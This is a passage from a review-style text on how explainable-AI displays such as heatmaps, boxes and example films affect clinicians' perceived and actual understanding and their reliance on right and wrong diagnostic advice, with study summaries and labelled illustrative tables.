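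The mean gap can hide large individual errors. If half the group overestimates their understanding by 5 and the other half underestimates it by 5, the mean gap is zero even though everyone is wrong, so researchers should also report the average size of the gap, ignoring direction. They can learn more by asking clinicians for a confidence rating between 50% and 100% after each prediction. A radiologist whose confidence averages 80% but who gets 55% right is overconfident by 25 percentage points, and the individual ratings show which films she was overconfident about.

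### Why a rating minus a score is meaningless

Many studies already contain an agreement rating, such as "I understand the tool's decisions", and a test score. It is tempting to convert both to percentages and subtract. For a radiologist who chooses 6 on a scale from 1 to 7 and scores 11 out of 20, the answer depends on the conversion:

| Conversion (illustration) | Rating | Score | "Gap" in points |
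|---|---|---|---|
| Each divided by its maximum | 86% | 55% | 31 |
| Rating placed between the lowest and highest options | 83% | 55% | 28 |
| The same, with the score corrected for guessing | 83% | 10% | 73 |

None of these numbers is right, because a 6 on an agreement scale doesn't correspond to any number of correct predictions. The "gap" also depends on the difficulty of the test. With easier films, the same radiologist might score 17, and the first row's gap would shrink to 1 point even though her knowledge and her opinion of it hadn't changed. Having her estimate her score avoids this problem if she knows what the test is like, because the estimate and the score then refer to the same test.

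Standardising the two measures so that each has an average of zero does not solve the problem either, because the average gap is then zero however overconfident the group is. Researchers who have only ratings and scores can still report the effect of the explanation on each, and check whether people who gave higher ratings also scored higher.

Asking clinicians to estimate how well they can predict a tool's output does not entirely replace asking them to rate their understanding. A clinician may feel that she understands why a tool marks certain films without expecting to predict its next output. Collecting both measures takes a minute, and if only one rises, researchers learn something about what clinicians mean by "understand".

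### The evidence from clinicians

Hardly any studies have compared clinicians' perceived and actual understanding. The most relevant study, *Translating the machine* (Wysocki, Mak and colleagues, 2025), examines an AI that detects eye complications from cancer drugs. It analyses optical coherence tomography scans, which show the layers of the retina in cross-section. One investigator interviewed 27 clinicians, introduced them to basic AI concepts and realistic cases, and asked them to assess the AI's outputs.

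*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which healthcare professionals evaluated explanations. It reports that clinicians' actual comprehension varied across six types of output, and that clinicians often overestimated how well they understood. If this is right, it is direct evidence that asking clinicians whether they understand an explanation is a poor substitute for testing them.

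However, this finding needs to be treated with caution. Ud Din and colleagues call the participants 27 ophthalmologists, but Wysocki and colleagues list 10 ophthalmic specialists, 10 ophthalmic practitioners and 7 oncologists. The review also describes the result with varying strength. It says in one place that self-assessments "often diverged" from comprehension, which would include underestimates, in another that they often overestimated it, and in the discussion that self-reports "systematically overestimate" it. The review gives no figure for the gap. The study's abstract describes agreement ratings for understanding, trust and readiness to use AI, but does not mention a comprehension test or a gap. The finding is a good reason to compare perceived with actual understanding, but until someone reports the gap with numbers, it is a weak basis for saying how overconfident clinicians are.

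The abstract reports that explanations raised trust when the AI's output matched expert opinion. In complex cases where the AI was wrong, explanations rightly lowered experienced clinicians' trust, while less experienced clinicians responded inconsistently. The experienced clinicians may have understood the AI better, or simply recognised a wrong answer. All 27 participants broadly agreed that they knew too little about working with AI and wanted more training, so a general question about AI knowledge would not have revealed any overestimate of how well they understood particular outputs.

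The wider literature does not supply the missing evidence. Ud Din and colleagues found 33 studies that explicitly measured whether clinicians could understand an explanation, and 25 of them reported a positive effect. But these studies include both clarity ratings and comprehension tasks, so the total does not show how many of the 25 tested comprehension.

### What happens when lay people have to explain

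The best-known evidence that people overestimate their understanding comes from psychology and predates modern explainable AI. In *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002), Rozenblit and Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. After writing step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices worked, participants rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth.

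Rozenblit and Keil tested whether any difficult task lowers people's opinion of themselves by repeating the procedure with other kinds of knowledge, including capital cities and the plots of films. They found much less overconfidence, so the illusion seems to be strongest for explanations of how things work. It was also larger for devices with mostly visible parts than for those with mostly hidden parts, perhaps because people mistake what they can see for what they know. A heatmap likewise shows a small part of a model's workings and hides the rest, although Rozenblit and Keil didn't study clinicians or AI.

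Chromik, Eiband and colleagues brought the method to explainable AI in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021). Their participants, 40 in a supervised study and 107 online, had no technical training. They used a spreadsheet-like display of SHAP explanations for single predictions to work out how the model behaved overall. They rated their understanding of the model before and after being tested on it, and their ratings fell.

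Asking people to rate their understanding before and after a test shows whether they come to think their first rating was too high, but not whether their second is accurate. Researchers can check that by asking people to estimate their scores instead. Suppose a radiologist expects to predict 16 of 20 outputs correctly, takes the test without feedback, guesses that she got 13 right, and then learns that she got 11. Taking the test reduced her overestimate from 5 to 2. A hospital could also use such a test in training, since it corrects some overconfidence before anyone reveals the answers.

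### Ratings and performance in lay studies

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) examined whether people's opinions of explanations predict how much the explanations help them. It tested five explanation methods on text and tabular data with participants who were not clinicians. Participants predicted a model's outputs, including its outputs for altered inputs. Few methods clearly helped. LIME helped with tabular data, and a method based on prototypical examples helped with altered inputs. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones were useful.

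Buçinca, Lin and colleagues used a more practical task in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*. Lay participants judged the fat content of meals with the help of an AI. Their trust and preferences did not predict how well they performed. Results from a separate task, in which people predicted the AI's decision from its explanation, did not predict performance either. The second finding is a problem for treating forward simulation as the gold standard, because even people who actually get better at predicting the model may not make better decisions.

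Ratings may be somewhat informative when an explanation is accurate. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 200 graduates recruited online. Each saw wiggly curves that a simulated AI had labelled A or B. Class A curves had an added peak and class B curves had an added valley, but the rest of each curve had peaks and valleys of similar size, so only the heatmap showed where to look. It did not show whether the feature there was a peak or a valley, so participants could not infer the label from the heatmap alone.

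Baer and colleagues shifted the heatmap so that it overlapped the real feature by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, and assigned a separate group to each level. After 20 practice curves with feedback, participants predicted the labels of 20 more and described the pattern they thought the AI used.

| Overlap | Labels predicted correctly | Named the right feature | Named a wrong feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 | 31 of 51 |
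| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 | 25 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 | 37 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 | 33 of 48 |

The remaining participants named no pattern or described only the heatmap. Even with a perfect heatmap, some people did very well while others scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. In the two lowest groups, nobody scored above 75%. The difference between the 100% and 85% groups was inconclusive.

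Participants also rated the explanations on five items adapted from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. The ratings correlated with accuracy only in the group with fully correct heatmaps. In the 70% and 55% groups, the lack of correlation is weak evidence that ratings become worthless once an explanation is slightly unfaithful, because most of the variation in accuracy was luck. Guessing on 20 two-way questions produces a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, and these groups had standard deviations of 13.1 and 12.5 points. The 85% group provides better evidence. Its standard deviation of 17.9 points suggests real differences in understanding, yet the ratings still did not correlate with accuracy. With 51 people, however, a weak correlation could have gone undetected.

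The faithfulness check is more important in a clinical study because clinicians usually can't tell whether a heatmap is faithful, so they can't tell whether to trust their own sense of understanding.

### What a rise in perceived understanding leaves open

Vision-language models make it easy to add a paragraph of text to any heatmap, and people like the result. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 online participants seven explanation displays, such as SHAP plots and a heatmap of a circuit board, with and without text about them written by GPT-5.6 Sol, in an order that varied between participants. On five-point scales, agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 when the text was present, with increases for all seven displays, and trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. An earlier group of 63 people, who read text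 by an older model, showed the same pattern.

The participants did not take a comprehension test. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that the text could have helped people understand the displays or created an illusion of understanding, and that their results fit both. Their statistical analysis links nearly all of the rise in trust (0.24 of 0.26 points) to the rise in perceived understanding. This link doesn't show whether the understanding was real, since an illusion of understanding could raise trust just as well.

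It is also unclear what the participants were responding to. GPT-5.6 Sol was instructed to include any relevant improvements in accuracy, and its text for the circuit board mentioned that heatmaps had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82% to 93%. That is a good reason to trust the system, but it isn't in the heatmap and doesn't explain how the model works. Participants who gained confidence from this sentence would have raised the trust score and perhaps the understanding score.

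The language model received a picture of each display and some background, but no information about how the model being explained works. If a heatmap is unfaithful to that model, an accurate description of the heatmap will be just as unfaithful and easier to believe.

A follow-up study could distinguish the two explanations by adding a forward-simulation test and asking participants to estimate their scores beforehand. If scores rose as much as estimates, the text would have taught people something about the model. If only estimates rose, the text would have widened the gap between perceived and actual understanding. A third group could read a placebo text. The original participants were lay people, and those with less experience of explanation tools gained more from the text, so the effect on radiologists could be smaller.

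### Three possible causes

Researchers have proposed several reasons why explanations might raise perceived understanding more than actual understanding. The evidence for them is uneven, and nearly all of it comes from studies of lay people.

Fluent presentation may contribute to the gap, because people may mistake ease of reading for an understanding of the model. Testing this requires changing the form of an explanation while keeping its content the same. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (2024) comes close, presenting the same kind of explanation for a medical risk tool as either text or a chart. Among 99 lay participants, perceived understanding averaged 6.55 for the text and 5.49 for the chart. Among 69 medical students, it was practically the same, at 6.73 for the text and 6.81 for the chart. Fluency may therefore matter less for people with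 medical training, although the students had hardly any experience with medical AI. The test of actual understanding asked participants to recognise the definition of the explanation, but the analysis combined the two formats, so it is unclear whether the text also improved comprehension.

The placebo result from Eiband and colleagues' nutrition study is also consistent with fluency as the cause. But they compared the placebo text with no text, so the mere presence of a reason could have raised perceived understanding.

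A heatmap that matches a radiologist's own finding may also make her overestimate how well she understands the tool. If it highlights the rim of air she has just found, she may conclude that the tool reasons as she does. Psychologists call this belief projection, the assumption that someone or something else shares one's own beliefs. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021) studied it in 631 people who had to predict an image classifier's choices. Saliency maps made their predictions more accurate when the classifier was wrong and less accurate when it was right.

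This result goes against the simplest version of the idea, that maps strengthen projection. The maps seem to have weakened it by reminding people that the classifier could make mistakes. But the results combine all maps, and a map that matches a person's own view could still have the opposite effect from one that looks odd. The figures also cover only people's predictions of what the classifier would do, so they don't show how well people thought they understood it.

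The mix of films in a test can decide whether heatmaps appear to help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that heatmaps raise the accuracy of radiologists' predictions by 10 percentage points on films the tool gets wrong and lower it by 5 points on films it gets right. In a test with equal numbers of each, the net effect is a gain of 2.5 points. In a clinic where the tool is right on 90% of films, it is a loss of 3.5 points. Researchers should therefore report the two effects separately.

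To test the matching idea, researchers could ask radiologists to mark the finding on each film before seeing the heatmap, then compare films where the heatmap covers the marked area with films where it doesn't. If a match makes radiologists more confident in predicting the tool's outputs but no more accurate, it is contributing to the gap. The comparison should use only faithful heatmaps, because otherwise a mismatch could mean either that the tool used another area or that the heatmap is wrong.

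The last candidate, reading more into an explanation than it contains, has the most support. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, a fully correct heatmap showed only where the important part of the curve was. Yet 31 of the 51 people who saw such heatmaps confidently or hesitantly supplied a wrong rule of their own, such as one about the curve's overall trend. Some participants who predicted the labels well also described the wrong rule, so a person can learn to use a display and still misunderstand the model behind it.

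*The Illusion of Competence* (Sieker, Junker and colleagues, 2024) found a related error with written explanations. In the study, systems answered questions about pictures that 160 lay participants saw in colour. Half of the participants saw only the systems' answers, and the other half also saw their explanations. For half of the items, the researchers secretly gave the systems a grey version of the picture. They used only questions that the systems answered correctly with colour and incorrectly without it. One system that had received a grey picture still referred to "a large yellow shiny cylinder".

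Sieker and colleagues expected the explanations to help people notice that the system could not see colour, but the explanations instead generally raised people's ratings of the system's competence, whether or not it had received colour. People may have taken the word "yellow" as a sign that the system could recognise yellow, which the explanation did not establish. Competence ratings are closer to a measure of trust than of perceived understanding. Still, a vision-language model that writes "a thin pleural line" beside a chest X-ray could mislead a radiologist in the same way, because the phrase doesn't prove that the line influenced the prediction.

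Comprehension questions can measure whether clinicians read too much into an explanation if some of the answer options go beyond what the display shows. For a Grad-CAM heatmap, one such option would be "the tool would have missed the pneumothorax without this area". If the clinicians who choose these options also have the largest gaps between perceived and actual understanding, improving the legend might help more than improving the algorithm.

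### Does the gap matter?

Some researchers take the gap as a reason to stop relying on explanations at the bedside. *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues that current methods cannot reliably explain a decision about an individual patient. A heatmap shows which part of an image was important to the model, but clinicians must decide what in that part mattered, and people tend to assume it was whatever they would have looked for. The paper recommends prioritising thorough validation on data from the developer's own hospitals and from elsewhere. Doctors have similarly prescribed paracetamol for decades without fully knowing how it works, because trials have established what it does. On this view, it matters little whether clinicians understand a model that has been shown to work, and a false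 feeling of understanding is an avoidable risk.

Others hold that people need reasons to contest an output. A validation study measures how often a tool is right across many patients, but a radiologist has to decide about one. If most patients in the validation data had chest drains, the invented tool's excellent accuracy would be weak evidence that it works for an untreated patient in the emergency department. A faithful heatmap centred on a drain would give the radiologist a specific reason to overrule the tool, which an accuracy figure cannot do. She also has to sign the report, and it is hard to take responsibility for a conclusion if she can't question its basis.

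Advocates of validation can reply that better validation would fix the problem of a badly chosen group of patients. Investigators could test the tool separately on patients without drains and put the result in the instructions. A heatmap helps the radiologist object to an output only if it is faithful. If it is plausible but unfaithful, it gives her a reason to accept an output she should have challenged.

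Investigators can only test the groups they think of, and an odd-looking heatmap may be what first leads someone to suspect that drains matter. This is a reason to show heatmaps to developers and auditors, who can examine hundreds of films and follow up with edited images. Ghassemi and colleagues accept this use. It doesn't follow that a radiologist with a few minutes for each film will benefit in the same way.

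The two sides are closer than they seem, because a person can contest an output without a heatmap. *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics* (Ploug and Holm, 2020) argues that patients should be able to challenge an AI diagnosis, and should have information about the data the system uses, its possible biases, its performance, and the division of work between the system and health professionals. Good validation and documentation would provide most of this information. The two sides still disagree about whether explaining an individual output gives clinicians any more help in rejecting wrong advice and keeping right advice.

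If clinicians report that they can see how a tool works but can't anticipate what it will do, their reports are poor evidence that the tool has become less opaque. That gap matters for a manufacturer that claims greater transparency, whether or not it changes clinicians' decisions. For patients, the gap matters only if it changes decisions, and its size doesn't show whether it does. Prinster and colleagues found that explanations can affect physicians' decisions without the physicians noticing, so researchers also have to observe what clinicians do when the tool's advice is right and when it is wrong.

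## Measuring trust through what clinicians do with right and wrong advice

A radiologist may overrule a tool she says she trusts. She may also follow one she says she distrusts, even when it is wrong, for example because she is tired or can't interpret the film. Researchers therefore measure reliance directly, by giving clinicians both right and wrong advice and recording their diagnoses.

### First diagnosis, advice and final diagnosis

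The most informative design has three steps. The clinician records a diagnosis, sees the tool's advice and records a final diagnosis. *A domain knowledge-based interpretable deep learning system* used these steps for breast ultrasound: nine radiologists rated the images alone, and could then change their ratings after seeing the AI's risk estimate and matching prototype images. Since researchers know the true diagnosis, they can sort the readings as follows:

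| First diagnosis | Advice | Final diagnosis | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | The reader switched to right advice (appropriate reliance) |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | The reader rejected right advice (under-reliance) |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The reader held firm (appropriate reliance) |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | The reader gave up a right diagnosis (over-reliance, if the final diagnosis matches the advice) |
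| Right | Right | Right | The reader and the tool agreed throughout |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The reader stayed wrong, perhaps because the tool confirmed the mistake |

The simplest measure is agreement, the share of final diagnoses that match the advice. It is a poor measure of how much the advice influenced the clinician. If a radiologist and a tool are each right on 90% of films and make unrelated mistakes, they will agree on 82% of yes-or-no diagnoses even if she never looks at the tool's advice.

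Switching is more useful because it counts only readings in which the clinician first disagreed with the tool, and asks how often she then adopted its answer. But it adds together switches that correct a mistake and switches that cause one. Schemmer and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore proposed two separate rates:

relative AI reliance = switches to right advice ÷ readings with a wrong first diagnosis and right advice

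relative self-reliance = right first diagnoses kept ÷ readings with a right first diagnosis and wrong advice

A clinician who accepts all the right advice and rejects all the wrong advice scores 1 on both rates. One who always follows the tool scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, and one who ignores it scores 0 on the first and 1 on the second. Neither rate includes readings in which the clinician and the tool made the same mistake. The advice may still do harm in those readings by making the clinician more certain, so researchers should ask for a confidence rating before and after the advice.

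Terminology in this field is inconsistent. According to the review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a clinician who switches from a wrong diagnosis to correct AI advice shows "correct AI reliance" in one scheme and "beneficial over-reliance" in another. Researchers can avoid this confusion by reporting the counts for each sequence of initial diagnosis, AI advice and final diagnosis.

### More reliance with less protection

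In this illustration, radiologists use the invented pneumothorax tool with and without a heatmap. In each condition, the radiologist's first diagnosis differed from the tool's in 60 readings. The tool was right in 40 of these and wrong in 20.

| Illustration | AI-only | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| First wrong, tool right: switched | 28 of 40 (70%) | 34 of 40 (85%) |
| First right, tool wrong: held firm | 11 of 20 (55%) | 7 of 20 (35%) |
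| Followed the tool, right or wrong | 37 of 60 (62%) | 47 of 60 (78%) |
| Final diagnosis right | 39 of 60 (65%) | 41 of 60 (68%) |

With the heatmap, the radiologists relied on the tool more and made two more correct diagnoses overall. But the tool's errors also led them to abandon 13 correct diagnoses, compared with nine without the heatmap. Reporting only reliance and accuracy would make the heatmap look like a success.

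The heatmap made the radiologists more likely to follow the AI's advice, but no better at telling right advice from wrong. In the AI-only condition, they followed right advice 70% of the time and wrong advice 45% of the time, a difference of 25 percentage points. With the heatmap, they followed right advice 85% of the time and wrong advice 65% of the time, a difference of 20 points.

Whether the heatmap helps overall also depends on who reads the films. It adds 15 points to the first rate and takes 20 from the second, so it improves overall accuracy only if readings of the first kind outnumber those of the second by more than four to three. Residents might exceed that ratio because they make more mistakes that the tool can correct. Specialists might fall below it, in which case the heatmap would lower their overall accuracy.

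Real experiments have produced similar patterns. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led to higher relative AI reliance than explanations based on features alone, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. The estimates were imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.0% to 24.6% for the fall in self-reliance. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested advice from AI systems that combine several types of data and found that explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper warns against treating the overall gain as evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. Both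 experiments are more useful here as examples of the measures than as evidence about radiologists.

### How the first diagnosis can change the second

Recording a first diagnosis may itself change what the clinician does next. She may anchor on it, as Jin and colleagues suspected their neurosurgeons did, and she may be harder to mislead than a clinician who sees the tool's output before forming a view. Some of the radiologists Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong interviewed already read the film before opening the AI output, so the three steps are fairly realistic for them, although they don't normally have to record their first impression.

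Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting radiographers’ interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, suspected this kind of anchoring. They studied 12 reporting radiographers from across the UK, who have extra training and write diagnostic reports. Each read 18 X-ray examinations of the hand, arm or shoulder, giving a diagnosis before seeing heatmaps and then the tool's verdict of "pathology" or "no pathology". The radiographers said this feedback would change their minds in two of 216 readings, might in 35 and would not in 179.

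The radiographers definitely switched in only two of 216 readings, but they had little reason to switch, since they fully disagreed with the tool's verdict in only 23. They also reported what they would do rather than giving a second diagnosis. Trust was unrelated to switching, though two definite switches are too few to reveal much of a relationship with anything. Trust did rise with agreement between the heatmap and the radiographer's own localisation, with a correlation of about 0.58. The study can't establish whether the radiographers were right to keep their diagnoses, because Rainey and colleagues had no independent diagnoses and used the participants' majority opinion as the truth.

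Researchers can test for anchoring by asking a random half of the readers for a first diagnosis. If the two halves give different final diagnoses with the same advice, recording a first diagnosis has changed their behaviour. Researchers can't calculate Schemmer and colleagues' two rates for the half without a first diagnosis, but they can compare that half's final diagnoses with those of clinicians who read the same films without AI.

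Clinicians also change their minds without any advice. *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* describes one way to estimate how often. Four radiologists classified 200 cropped mammogram images as benign or malignant, and again six weeks later so that researchers could check each reader's consistency. A closer control for a study of switching would be a second look a few minutes later, without advice. If clinicians corrected four of 40 mistakes on that second look, researchers should not credit the tool with all 28 switches in the illustration.

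### Boxes and example films with 220 physicians

Prinster and colleagues ran the largest experiment on how the type of explanation changes physicians' response to right and wrong advice about chest X-rays. They recruited 132 radiologists and 88 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, all practising in the United States. Three quarters were residents. Each doctor first opened an X-ray in a working image viewer, without recording a diagnosis, and then saw advice from ChestAId, supposedly a deep-learning tool that performed about as well as experts. The doctor could accept, edit or reject the advice.

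ChestAId did not exist. Radiologists had prepared the advice and drawn the explanations. Each doctor read eight films, with right advice on six and wrong advice on two. Chance decided which films came with wrong advice, and also which of two types of explanation the doctor saw throughout:

- A local explanation put a box around the part of the film that had supposedly informed the advice.
- A global explanation showed a typical film of the suggested diagnosis next to the patient's film, with text saying that the tool had found them similar.

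| | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with right advice | 92.8% (541 of 583) | 85.3% (617 of 723) |
| Accuracy with wrong advice | 23.6% (45 of 191) | 26.1% (62 of 238) |
| Mean time on right advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Mean time on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

The advice strongly influenced doctors' accuracy. Across both explanations, doctors were right on 89% of readings with right advice and 25% with wrong advice. Harder films don't explain this difference, because every film appeared with right advice for some doctors and wrong advice for others. Nobody read the films without AI, so the experiment can't separate how much right advice helped from how much wrong advice hurt.

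When the advice was right, doctors were significantly more accurate with local explanations (boxes) than with example films. The gap was 7.5 percentage points, but it shrinks to 3.7 without two cases, a rib fracture and a hiatus hernia. For the rib fracture, 64% of doctors were right with the box and 46% with the example film. For the hiatus hernia, the figures were 97% and 80%. The boxes may have helped simply by showing doctors where to look.

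Prinster and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between local and global explanations when the advice was wrong. Each doctor read only two such films, so this is weak evidence that the two types work equally well. A rough calculation that treats the 429 readings as independent suggests that accuracy with local explanations could be anywhere from 11 percentage points lower to 6 points higher than with global ones. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because readings by the same doctor or of the same film tend to be similar.

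Prinster and colleagues also measured "simple trust", which they describe as reliance without verification. They calculated it by dividing how closely the final diagnosis aligned with the advice by the seconds the doctor spent on it. Doctors aligned with the advice faster when they saw local explanations, and the effect was about as large for wrong advice as for right advice. The researchers conclude that these explanations may reduce under-reliance on right advice but increase over-reliance on wrong advice.

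The speed could have a less worrying explanation, which is that comparing two films takes longer than looking at a box. A doctor who checked both displays equally carefully would still align faster with the box. To tell quick reading from careless reading, researchers could record whether the doctor went back to the original film, or place some boxes where any careful reader would reject them.

For each film, the doctors rated whether the advice was useful and whether they would consult the assistant again. Prinster and colleagues detected no effect of explanation type on these ratings or on the doctors' confidence in their diagnoses. A manufacturer relying on the ratings would have had no reason to prefer one display over the other, even though the doctors' accuracy with right advice differed by more than seven points between them. Neither rating measures perceived transparency, which could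 have differed between the groups.

When the advice was right, the benefit of local explanations also depended on whether the doctor was a radiologist and on the tool's stated confidence, which ranged from 65% to 94%. Radiologists did better with boxes than with example films only when confidence was low, and the other doctors only when it was high. Prinster and colleagues suggest that boxes shown with high confidence swayed the non-specialists, and that radiologists were especially sceptical of example films shown with low confidence. At high confidence the boxes were also tighter and the example films more typical, so the explanations changed along with the percentage.

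The biggest gap in the design is that it has no condition in which clinicians get AI advice without an explanation, so it can't show whether either display is better or worse than no explanation. Gaube and colleagues (2023), whom Prinster and colleagues cite, found that local explanations improved diagnosis compared with unexplained advice. That study used only right advice, so it doesn't fill the gap for wrong advice.

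### Real errors tend to fall on difficult films

*2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues, 2024) included both conditions that Prinster and colleagues left out. Sixty-nine physicians, 25 of them radiologists, each diagnosed 12 chest X-rays: three without AI, three with the AI's diagnosis alone, three with the diagnosis and an optional saliency map, and three with the diagnosis and four example X-rays. Physicians had confirmed that the examples showed the AI's diagnosis.

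The last display is the "2-factor retrieval" of the title. It lets clinicians verify the diagnosis by comparing films, but shows almost nothing about how the model reached it. The predictions were real model outputs, and the researchers chose films so that the model was right on two thirds of them.

| Display | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% |
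| Diagnosis only | 64% | 27% |
| Diagnosis and saliency map | 65% | 25% |
| Diagnosis and example films | 69% | 27% |

The first row shows that physicians were just as inaccurate on the films in the right-hand column when they had no AI to mislead them. Without that row, the column would look like severe over-reliance. The model seems to have made its mistakes on films that people also find difficult. Any study that uses a model's real errors can have this problem, which Prinster and colleagues avoided by pairing the same films with right and wrong advice.

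Solomon and colleagues conclude that physicians trusted the AI too much, but also that they fell back on their own expertise when it was wrong. These conclusions are hard to reconcile, and the accuracy figures can't show which is right. A physician who would have made a different mistake alone but adopts the AI's mistake is wrong either way, so accuracy doesn't show the influence of the advice. Recording a first diagnosis, or at least reporting how often the final one matched the AI's error, would reveal it.

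The claim that example films outperform the other displays is also weakly supported. Accuracy with right advice was five points higher with example films than with the diagnosis alone, but the confidence intervals overlapped (57% to 81% and 51% to 76%, respectively). Radiologists scored 65% with example films, 60% with the diagnosis alone and 50% with the saliency map. Each of those percentages is based on roughly 50 readings, so a ten-point difference is about five readings. Since the saliency map was optional, some physicians in that condition may never have opened it.

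A smaller study with an AI-only condition found signs of the harm that Prinster and colleagues feared. Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model*, asked six radiologists to rate the malignancy of 36 lung nodules on CT images. For a third of the nodules, the radiologists saw only the model's rating. For another third, they also saw scores for attributes such as roundness and margin sharpness, and for the rest, they also saw an example image for each attribute. The model was wrong on half the nodules in each set, far more often than in normal use.

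When the model was right, the radiologists' accuracy rose as the explanations became more detailed. When it was wrong, attribute scores alone made little difference, but accuracy fell when example images were shown as well. The radiologists also tended to be more confident in the model's wrong ratings when they were given more explanation. Five of the six nonetheless said that the attribute scores had rather helped them judge malignancy, and three said the same of the example images.

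Gallée and colleagues present the results as box plots without significance tests. Each combination of display and correctness contained only six nodules, and the nodules differed between displays, so one or two awkward cases could have produced the pattern. The radiologists also saw flat images instead of the scrollable scans they were used to, which may have made them more willing to accept help. In *Proto-Caps*, a later paper on the model, Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2025) call the explanations persuasive and suggest using them mainly in development and testing. In the clinic, they would have the system intervene only when its output suggests that a radiologist has missed a malignancy.

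In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a larger study of mammography, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) analysed 2,760 decisions by 92 radiologists. In one experiment, the radiologists received no information, some information or extensive information explaining the AI's suggestions. In another, the researchers tried to influence the radiologists' attitude to AI beforehand. The radiologists followed both right and wrong suggestions, and neither the additional information nor the attempt to change their attitude did much to protect them from the wrong ones. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues call the work a pilot study, and it doesn't establish that no explanation could help. But it is evidence against the hope that radiologists will catch a tool's mistakes if they have more to inspect.

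### When an explanation leads clinicians away from right advice

Explanations can also reduce reliance, and in one study they did so while trust rose. In *Diagnostic decisions of specialist optometrists exposed to ambiguous deep-learning outputs*, Carmichael, Costanza and colleagues (2024) asked 30 optometrists at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London to assess retinal scans. Each optometrist assessed ten cases without AI, ten with the AI's probabilities for different diagnoses, and ten with those probabilities and a segmentation, a coloured overlay marking features such as fluid. The order of the three formats varied between groups.

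The researchers deliberately chose many wrong or ambiguous outputs. They give the share of wrong outputs as 20% in the methods, but as 30% (90 of 300 readings in each AI format) in the results.

| | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| AI right: optometrist agreed | 199 of 210 (95%) | 174 of 210 (83%) |
| AI wrong: optometrist was right | 25 of 90 (28%) | 30 of 90 (33%) |
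| AI wrong: optometrist made the same mistake | 58 of 90 (64%) | 53 of 90 (59%) |
| Right overall | 224 of 300 (75%) | 204 of 300 (68%) |

Without AI, the optometrists were right on 81% of readings. The overlay made them significantly less likely to agree with the AI when its advice was right, and made no significant difference when the advice was wrong. Yet they reported significantly more trust in the AI, on a five-point scale, when they had seen the overlay. If Carmichael and colleagues had measured only trust, they would have reported that explanation made clinicians more willing to depend on the AI.

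Two scans suggest why. On a scan of a healthy eye, the overlay marked traces of a thin membrane on the retina. The AI's diagnosis was "normal", but seven of 30 optometrists diagnosed a membrane. On another scan, the overlay marked small pockets of possible fluid, and 11 diagnosed the wet form of macular degeneration instead of the dry form. The classifier makes its diagnosis from the segmentation, so the overlay accurately showed part of the computation. Such a display can still mislead, because the classifier had learned from experts which traces to disregard, and the optometrists saw the traces without that knowledge.

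Agreement with right advice fell by 25 readings, and 16 of those came from the difference between those two scans and their counterparts in the diagnosis-only format. The overlay always appeared with the same ten cases, which Carmichael and colleagues had matched to the others by diagnosis and difficulty. If the matching was imperfect, some of the overlay's apparent effect is due to the cases. Some of the "mistakes" are also debatable, because a specialist might accept either "normal" or "membrane" for an eye with a harmless trace.

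Clinicians may also reject right advice because a heatmap looks misplaced. *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) shows how this could happen. Eight radiologists assessed 300 cases alone, and again at least two weeks later with the AI's suggested risk grades, its estimated probability of malignancy and a heatmap. They detected 74.0% of the malignant lesions with this help and 67.9% without it, and identified benign lesions about equally well both times.

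The radiologists changed 237 of their 2,400 risk grades. The breakdown in the text adds up to more than 237, but the separate counts for junior and senior readers match the total and imply that 175 changes went in the right direction and 62 in the wrong one. Zhong and colleagues report that the radiologists changed a grade only when they thought the heatmap focused on a clinically relevant area, and take this as a sign that the radiologists used the AI selectively and correctly.

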